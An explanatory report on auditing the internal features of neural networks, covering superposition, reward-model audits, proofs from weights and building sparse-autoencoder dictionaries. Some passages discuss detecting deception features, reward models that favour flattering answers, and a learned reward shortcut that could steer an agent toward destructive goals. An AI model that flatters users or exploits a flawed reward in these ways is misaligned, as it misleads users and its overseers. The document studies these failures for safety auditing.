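# Auditing the internal features of large neural networks: listing what is represented and ruling out what is not

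## What it means to audit a network's features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Its designers choose the training procedure, which sets the numbers (the weights) used in these steps, but nobody specifies which properties of the input the trained network should represent. A feature audit examines the inside of the network and aims to establish which properties it represents, and which ones it does not represent or does not use.

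Ruling out what a network represents is harder than listing what it does represent, and is usually what matters for safety. Behavioural tests cannot do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since a model that passes ten thousand tests may fail the next. Looking inside the network could in principle get around this problem, but an auditor can overlook things there too, so much of the work is finding out what a given search would have missed.

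### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector called the activation for each token position, often with several thousand numbers. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds its result to the vector from the layer below. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers all take it as input, so it is a natural place to look for what the network has computed so far.

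A feature is a property that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the speaker is angry". Most methods assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed vector w. When the property is present, the activation contains some multiple of w, and a larger multiple when the property is stronger. With several features present, the multiples add up:

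h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each w is a feature's direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

A feature is hard to define strictly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study mostly from the AI company Anthropic. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature on a par with "cat". The second, "any property a human can understand", is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding may rely on chemistry that no human yet understands. They settled reluctantly on the third, properties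 to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add that a feature must also affect what the model does. That is reasonable, but a network may represent something without using it, and an auditor needs to distinguish the two, so "feature" here implies only representation.

The assumption about directions is also an approximation that works well for many properties but fails for some. There are wider doubts about whether any list of features fully describes a network.

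### Why one neuron need not mean one thing

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation in a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. If every neuron stood for one feature, an audit would be a long but simple task of labeling each neuron. Some neurons do stand for one feature, such as those in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves and little else. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

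Sometimes a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features, only because of the choice of coordinates. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, one on each. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition, a more troublesome problem that often causes them.

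Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap, each active feature also looks like a faint trace of several others, which researchers call interference. If the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together and interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training very small networks on artificial features. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when the features were common. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

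Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case. Two features are each on with probability p, independently, and the network stores both in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A simple nonlinear readout treats a positive h as a sign of f₁ and a negative h as a sign of f₂. It fails only when both features are on and cancel to zero. It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are, so an auditor who tried only linear readouts would badly underestimate what h holds.

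Researchers have not yet settled how far large language models rely on superposition. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in these models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores answers, and developers use those scores to train language models. It suits an audit unusually well because its whole output is one number.

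*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a judge choose between them, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.

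The reward model usually starts life as a language model itself. Its makers attach a small linear layer that turns the final activation, typically at the last token of the answer, into a score:

r = w · h + constant

The vector w is the reward direction. Whatever the network has computed about the answer can affect the score only through this one projection.

The training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. This model assigns each item i a hidden strength pᵢ and gives item i a probability of pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) of winning against item j. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the first term, gives

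P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13.

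The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own. Finding out what a reward model favours therefore means measuring how its score changes when something about the answer changes.

The formula also contains nothing about honesty or usefulness. Rewarding any trait that tends to separate chosen answers from rejected ones in the data will lower the loss, even if that trait is flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by rewriting plain answers to flatter the user. One rewritten answer, on the health benefits of exercise, began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Human judges favoured such rewrites about 50% of the time, and the four reward models in the study did so about as often. General-purpose language models acting as judges favoured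 them roughly 75–85% of the time. Models in this family may therefore favour flattery, but this is not certain, so an auditor has to check the particular model.

### The case for listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that the most promising way to get assurance that a model will never deliberately deceive was to "identify and enumerate over all features" in the network. Saying that a network has no deception feature is a claim about every feature it has, and a complete list makes such claims possible. The list would also help with dangers that nobody has thought of, because they would still appear somewhere on it, whereas a targeted search covers only threats that someone has already named.

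Superposition, in which features are represented by overlapping directions, makes it hard to list everything a network represents. If each neuron represented one feature, an auditor could list the features by going through the neurons. If the features were instead directions at right angles to each other, the auditor could find one, remove it, and repeat until nothing was left. When directions overlap, removing one also removes parts of others, and there is no easy way to know how many features to look for. Even crude checks become unreliable. An auditor might check whether the activation for a new input points the same way as the activations for known examples of deception, but unrelated features can also point partly the same way.

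*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats listing a network's features and removing superposition, the overlap between feature directions, as equivalent problems. Anyone with the full list of directions could use compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, to convert the activations into those of a larger network without overlaps. The paper proposed training networks that have no superposition, recovering the directions from an ordinary network afterwards, or combining the two. Many later papers have tried to recover the directions afterwards, chiefly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large set of directions from recorded activations.

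In a note to the same passage, Elhage and colleagues correct their own argument. Showing that a deception feature does not exist "isn't quite what we want", because a model that has to represent the world will represent bad behaviour too. A more useful claim would be that all such features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour.

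This seems right, and it applies even more clearly to reward models. A reward model has to detect flattery to penalise it, so an auditor who finds a flattery feature learns little about whether flattery raises or lowers the score. If the model was trained to penalise flattery, failing to find such a feature would be slightly worrying.

The corrected claim also requires more work to verify. "All deception features stay out of circuit X" covers every deception feature, so the auditor still needs the complete list, and now needs a map of the circuit as well. The list and the map must both hold on inputs unlike those the auditor tried, or as the paper puts it, "for the full distribution (and off distribution)". The argument establishes what a complete list would be useful for, but not whether anyone can produce one for a large network, which the paper expected to be very difficult for modern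 language models.

### Four claims of absence

An auditor first has to decide what counts as flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates exaggerated praise of the user from agreement with a user's false claim. In the language models studied, these had nearly perpendicular directions, and adding the praise direction to the activations increased praise while leaving agreement almost unchanged. An auditor looking for "sycophancy" in general might therefore check only for agreement and mistakenly clear a model of flattery. Here, flattery means exaggerated praise of the user. Even with that definition, "This reward model has no flattery feature" could mean at least four different things, which require very different amounts of evidence.

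The weakest claim of absence is that no entry in the inventory matches. An inventory is any labelled list of a network's parts or features, and here the auditor has searched one for anything to do with praising the user and found nothing. To support the claim, the auditor needs the list, a record of the search, and above all an estimate of coverage, the share of the network's features that the list contains. Without that estimate, the search reveals hardly anything about the network beyond what is on the list. It also helps to know that the method can find features of this kind. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports one for sycophantic praise.

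A stronger claim, which doesn't rely on the inventory, is that no probe of a stated class can read flattery from the activations. A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains to read a named property. To support the claim, the auditor needs many answers with and without flattery that are otherwise alike, and must show that probes at every layer do no better than guessing on fresh examples. The auditor also needs a positive control, a feature that the network certainly has and that the same kind of probe finds with the same amount of data. The class of probe matters because, in the example of two features stored in one number, a linear probe does poorly while a slightly more flexible one succeeds almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear score does not establish absence.

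Linear probes are especially informative at the last layer of a reward model, because the score is itself a linear readout of the final activation. If flattery raised the average score on the test answers, the score would itself be a linear probe for flattery. So if no linear probe on that activation beats a constant guess, flattering and plain answers must get the same score on average. This holds only for the answers in the test, and flattery could still raise some scores and lower others by amounts that cancel out.

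Often, though, a probe will succeed. Vennemeyer and colleagues could read praise from one language model with a simple linear direction by its eighth layer. The auditor may then want to claim that removing flattery does not change the output. This is close to what the 2022 correction requires, and it can be true even of a model in which flattery is on the inventory and any probe can find it. To test the claim, the auditor edits the activations to remove flattery, checks that probes can no longer find it, and compares the score gap between flattering and plain answers before and after. The test is too insensitive if removing a feature that certainly matters doesn't change the scores, and if removing a random direction changes them much, the edit is damaging the network. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which controls a behaviour may be only one of several representations of the same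 concept, so even after a clean result, the score may depend on a representation that the auditor never touched.

Strongest of all is a bound on behaviour for every input. For some small number ε, and for every prompt x and answer y,

r(x, y with flattery added) − r(x, y) ≤ ε

Testing cannot establish this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens each. It would take a mathematical proof from the weights and a formal definition of "y with flattery added", and it is hard to see how to define something so loose. Such a bound would not imply the weaker claims, since a model could satisfy it and still have a prominent flattery feature. Shi and colleagues likewise note that one level need not imply another in their six-level scale for positive claims, which runs from statistical presence to a faithful account of the mechanism and describes how much evidence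 a claim needs.

The bound is still close to what auditing a reward model requires, because training pushes a language model towards whatever answers score highest, and those may not resemble any in the auditor's test set.

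## Complete audits of small networks

For a few very small networks that perform toy tasks, researchers have come close to a complete audit, which would list everything the network represents and explain how it uses each item. These cases are useful because they show what evidence is needed to claim that a network does not represent something, and which parts of that evidence auditors cannot get from a large network.

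### Five features in two dimensions

The network in which Elhage and colleagues found a pentagon is small enough to audit by hand. Its input x is a list of five numbers, one per feature, each either zero or somewhere between 0 and 1. A matrix W with two rows and five columns compresses this list into two numbers, and the network then rebuilds the input from them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. After training on sparse features, the five columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

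Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at full strength. If the columns have length 1, Wᵀh is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The ReLU turns both negative entries into zero, so the larger overlaps cause no errors. The neighbouring features still have false outputs of 0.31. Columns about 1.2 long and a bias of −0.45 would remove these, but a feature at half strength would then come out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. Training settles on a slightly negative bias as a compromise.

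Filtering fails when certain pairs of features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, the five entries are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, so the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. But when each feature is present in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 2% of inputs.

An auditor can check this network by measuring the length of each column of W. A length near 1 means the network stores the corresponding feature, and a length near 0 means the network ignores it. If the training data had included a sixth feature and the network had ignored it, the sixth column would be zero. Changing that feature would then not change h for any input, because h = Wx is the whole computation. A probe could still partly predict the sixth feature from h if it tended to occur together with the first, so showing that the network does not store a feature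 does not show that no probe can read it.

The list is complete only because the experimenters invented the features. Someone who had only the activations would have to discover the directions, and might miss one without noticing. Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that each feature occupies as the squared length of the feature's column, divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the columns onto its direction. In the pentagon, each share is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, so the five shares add up to the two dimensions available. This total is a weak test for gaps, because if one direction is missing from the list, the recalculated shares of the other four still add up to 1.92.

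### Reverse-engineering modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) audited a network whose features they had not chosen. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the total wraps round to 0 at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, then worked out from its weights and activations how it finds the answer.

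The network first places each number a on several circles, by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. Next, the network combines the two numbers a and b by means of a standard identity (and a matching one for the sine):

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

This happens partly in the neurons and partly in attention, the component of a transformer that carries information from one token position to another. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum over frequencies of

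cos(w(a + b − c))

Each of these terms peaks at the right answer. A single term would separate the candidates poorly, since the runner-up would get 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network adds terms at five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the sum has a much clearer peak.

The first step of the network also contains a sixth frequency, which later steps hardly use, so it would belong in an inventory of what the network represents but not in one of what the network uses.

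The best evidence comes from deleting parts of the neuron activations. Five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, give ten directions in the space of these activations. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss halved when they deleted everything except these ten directions. Deleting only the ten raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. They concluded that the network relies on "these and *only* these 10 directions".

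This is a strong kind of absence claim, and it does not require a complete list of features, because deleting everything else in the network at once did no damage. But the formula leaves 5% of the variance in the output scores unexplained, and 79 of the 512 neurons fit the single-frequency description less well than the rest. The work also took a lot of manual effort. Three years later, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still addressing exactly how a two-layer network turns such features into the right answer.

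An audit like this does not necessarily cover other networks trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the algorithm above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others, including one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it then takes the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle in which the midpoint falls. The score for each candidate becomes

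|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. Networks compensate by using several circles.

Both algorithms can reach perfect accuracy and both start from numbers on circles, so neither a behavioural test nor a list of the input features would distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them partly by checking whether the score for the right answer depends on a − b. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs once they had isolated a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock formula.

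Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study placed the numbers on clear circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of the others to future work.

Later research has found more similarities among these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that different architectures learn closely related geometric shapes. Both may well be right at a coarser level of description. But the Pizza, unlike the Clock, has trouble with opposite pairs, so an auditor who wants to predict a network's errors still has to find out which one it uses.

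### Proofs from the weights

Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding the mechanism can replace most of that checking. Their task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random starting points and devised 102 proof strategies. Each strategy combines a calculation on a network's weights with a proof that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy.

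The networks solve the task in a simple way. Attention gives each number a weight, which grows about 3.4 times with every step up in size, so the largest number dominates. The network then copies whatever it attends to. The proofs exploit this to different degrees:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's computational paths separately ("cubic") | 34 million | 95.3% |
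| Use the full account of the mechanism ("sub-cubic") | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof only has to check certain simple sequences with at most three distinct numbers, because a network that answers correctly on those must also answer correctly on the more varied sequences related to them. The proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run every input and gives up less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy, which seems a very good trade. However, a guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the networks make about 13,000 on average. The guarantee also covers only average performance, and the strongest of the four absence claims needs a bound that holds for every input.

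Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation of the mechanism, so their guarantees weaken wherever that explanation is only approximately true. For example, the matrix that controls attention is the product of four smaller matrices, and a single component, about 600 times larger than the next, accounts for nearly all of it. Replacing the product with that component introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately, they had to allow for the worst way the four small errors could combine. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

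They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. One remedy they suggest is to seek guarantees only about typical cases. This would be a substantial loss for a reward model, since the answers that training favours may be untypical.

A proof can also test an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks trained on a family of algebraic problems that includes modular addition. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy, which is good evidence that the explanation of those networks left out little that was important. When the gap is wide, it can be hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the bound is crude.

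### One network, many explanations

An explanation can pass demanding tests that competing explanations also pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

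They listed every circuit in the network, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

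Their tests are perhaps too lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers on its own, even if nobody can explain what the deleted neurons did. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the neurons outside the circuit, which would presumably rule out many candidates. Networks trained to compute several functions had fewer explanations, so networks that perform more tasks may be less ambiguous.

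By contrast, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results don't prove that large language models have the same problem, but different dictionaries of one large network can also conflict.

An auditor can avoid some of this problem by choosing claims that do not depend on how the network's internals are interpreted. For example, flipping the first input of any network that computes XOR always changes the output, but the claim that the network never computes AND may be true under one interpretation and false under another. For the same reason, a claim about how much flattery changes a reward model's score is safer than a claim about the algorithm that produces the change.

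### Small learned reward functions

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to work out what small networks rewarded when scoring events in simple games. They expected this to be easier than understanding an agent trained on the reward, because a goal can be simple even when the way to reach it is complicated.

In one game, an agent moves around a grid and earns 1 point for reaching a goal block. The reward network receives two images, from before and after each move. The correct rule is to check whether the agent in the second image covers a goal block that was visible in the first. Michaud and colleagues measured how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel and found that the network almost ignored the first image. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image and 1 if none is. This shortcut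 works in the original game because an agent that reaches the block hides it from view.

They tested the guess on images they edited by hand. With the goal block removed, the network gave a score close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, the score was close to 0, and with many blocks it was negative.

The shortcut did surprisingly little harm. Agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new version of the game with two goals. The faulty reward would fail badly in a game with an object that destroys all the goal blocks, because it would lead the agent straight to that object.

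In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network depended mostly on the on-screen score display. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier, but an agent trained on that output still earned 540 points, against 712 for an agent trained with the display visible. A large change in a reward network's output may therefore matter very little for what an agent learns. Multiplying every reward by 10, for instance, leaves the best course of action unchanged. To address this, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a learned reward into a simpler one that is equivalent for training before inspecting it. They report that the result is often much easier to understand.

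These searches found faults, but they were not complete audits. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods are "not guaranteed" to reveal problems and could give engineers a false sense of security.

### What fails in larger networks

Elhage and colleagues had a list of the correct features for the pentagon network, and the mathematics of addition helps to show whether an explanation of a modular addition network makes sense. Nobody has a comparable list for tasks like "predict the next word" or "score this answer", so an auditor can only estimate how complete an inventory is.

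Guarantees also weaken with depth. In June 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extended compact proofs to a small language model that writes simple stories. Until then, researchers had needed to write proofs by hand for each network and task. The new method starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of latents, and in principle it turns any crosscoder into a proof. The error bound grows from layer to layer:

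error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 for every layer and each layer added a new error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers would be about 41, however small the real error was. The bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole story-writing model.

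Part of the new error arises when several latents affect the same neuron at once. The strongest latent typically supplied only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. This is progress on one source of error, but it has not yet produced a useful guarantee for a complete language model.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained firm guarantees about circuits in small image classifiers. They used software that can prove bounds on a network's output for every input in a region. With it, they checked that a circuit's output stayed close to the full network's output for all small changes to a set of images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling passed this check between 9.5% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset, whereas circuits found by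 their method always passed. Their method took between 3 and 50 minutes to find a circuit, compared with less than a second for sampling. The guarantee covers only small changes to the chosen images, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that such software remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

Finally, large networks have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because these were the longest they could feasibly check exhaustively. There are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. Faster hardware will not close that gap, so an auditor would have to deal with enormous groups of texts in a single step, as the cubic proof does with sequences of numbers. To do that, they would first need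 to know which features the network uses and how it combines them.

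## Building a feature dictionary for a large network

Auditing a large network against a list of its features requires building that list first, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The whole set of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. A latent may or may not match a feature of the network.

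To build a feature dictionary, researchers choose a layer and some text, collect activations, train the SAE, label the latents, and then check that they are real. Training has become fairly routine, but checking has not, and several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the usual checks are too easy to pass.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first tried the alternative of training networks without superposition, but abandoned it. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, they still found polysemantic neurons. A simple example shows why. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, which occur one at a time and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is 0.82. If it fires for either of two features, the loss is 0.69, so minimizing loss favors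 the neuron with two meanings.

### Choosing a layer and collecting activations

An SAE usually describes one layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where its researchers expected to find abstract features. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the neuron layers, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping it would have many features but not yet be specialised for predicting the next token. Early layers may be harder to compress. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports a higher reconstruction error at layer 8 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B than at layers 16 and 24.

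Next, the auditor runs a large amount of text through the network and records the activation at each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations and thought that more data made the latents sharper. The choice of text also matters, because an SAE is unlikely to learn a direction for something absent from its training data. An auditor interested in flattery should therefore include many flattering answers. Latents do sometimes generalise beyond the kind of data used to train the SAE. Those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* were learned from text alone, but some also responded to images of the same things.

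The activations need some cleaning. Researchers commonly rescale them to a standard length. A few activations are enormous, often at the first token of a sequence, and can dominate training because it minimises squared error. The Qwen team at Alibaba discarded these outliers when building its published set of dictionaries, *Qwen-Scope* (2026). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is devoted to this problem.

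### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a list f of latent strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one latent, so the second line is a sum of directions multiplied by strengths, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of constants to minimise the following loss, averaged over the recorded activations:

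loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The remaining term, known as the L1 penalty, rewards low total strength, which in practice means few active latents. λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

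This loss has no term for what a direction means or for how the network later uses the activation. Researchers hope that if the network builds each activation by adding a few feature directions, the description with the lowest loss will use those same directions.

Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over more powerful algorithms partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. This is less of a concern with an SAE, because its encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers.

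### Four ways to keep latents inactive

The L1 penalty also makes latents understate how strongly a feature is present. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1, and the feature is present at strength s. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature at strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and a feature weaker than 0.2 gets an activation of 0.

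*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this shrinkage on a small synthetic network. Bal kept each trained SAE's choice of active latents and readjusted only their strengths to fit the activations better. In the SAE with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error fell by 91%. An auditor who compares strengths or sets an alarm threshold on such a dictionary is therefore using values that are too low.

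Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and the loss is only the squared error. This removes the pressure to shrink the strengths. In Bal's test, the average strength in a TopK dictionary barely changed. TopK also lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ until the number looks right. In the OpenAI experiments, TopK gave a better reconstruction than the L1 version for the same number of active latents, and its advantage grew with scale.

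TopK's weakness is that it allows every token the same number of active latents, whether the token is a comma or the end of a complicated argument. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average number per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged and those below it become zero, so the number of active latents can also vary between tokens.

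### Width and the number of active latents

A wider dictionary can hold more features but takes more computation to train. The computation is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens, and wider dictionaries also need more tokens. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Ten times as many latents would therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and about 45 times the computation. Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

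Choosing the number of active latents is harder, because a dictionary can have a lower squared error and still recover fewer of the network's features. Bal's synthetic network stored 22 features in eight dimensions. A TopK dictionary of 128 latents with k set to 4 recovered the directions of all 22. With k set to 13, the squared error was about 34 times smaller, but the dictionary recovered only 11% of the directions. With enough active latents, an SAE can build any activation out of directions that correspond to nothing the network represents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) is about this danger.

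Too few active latents can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, because it could have a separate latent for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would be useless as an explanation.

The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and those in *Qwen-Scope* use 50 or 100. Nobody knows the right number for a real network, so it seems sensible to train dictionaries with several values and check which findings hold across them.

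### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training provides no signal for improving it, and it tends to stay inactive. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens.

Dead latents can greatly reduce the number of working latents in a dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that about 2% of latents were dead in its dictionary of 1 million, 35% in its dictionary of 4 million, and 65% in its dictionary of 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no precautions.

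Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by periodically resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss, which *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) writes out as

e = h − ĥ

auxiliary loss = |e − ê|²

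Here e is the part of the activation that the working latents did not reconstruct, and ê is the reconstruction of e from a selection of dead latents. The auxiliary loss therefore trains the dead latents to represent what the dictionary is missing. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in OpenAI's largest dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* gives the auxiliary loss a weight of 1/32 and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its dictionaries.

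The remedy is incomplete. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, found that dead latents still accumulated in BatchTopK dictionaries with a low number of active latents. Many of these latents still fired very occasionally, so an auditor looking for something rare should probably inspect them before discarding them.

### The scale of existing dictionaries

The one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 512 neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on it and studied one with 4,096 in detail. It was not yet clear whether the method would work on the large models people use.

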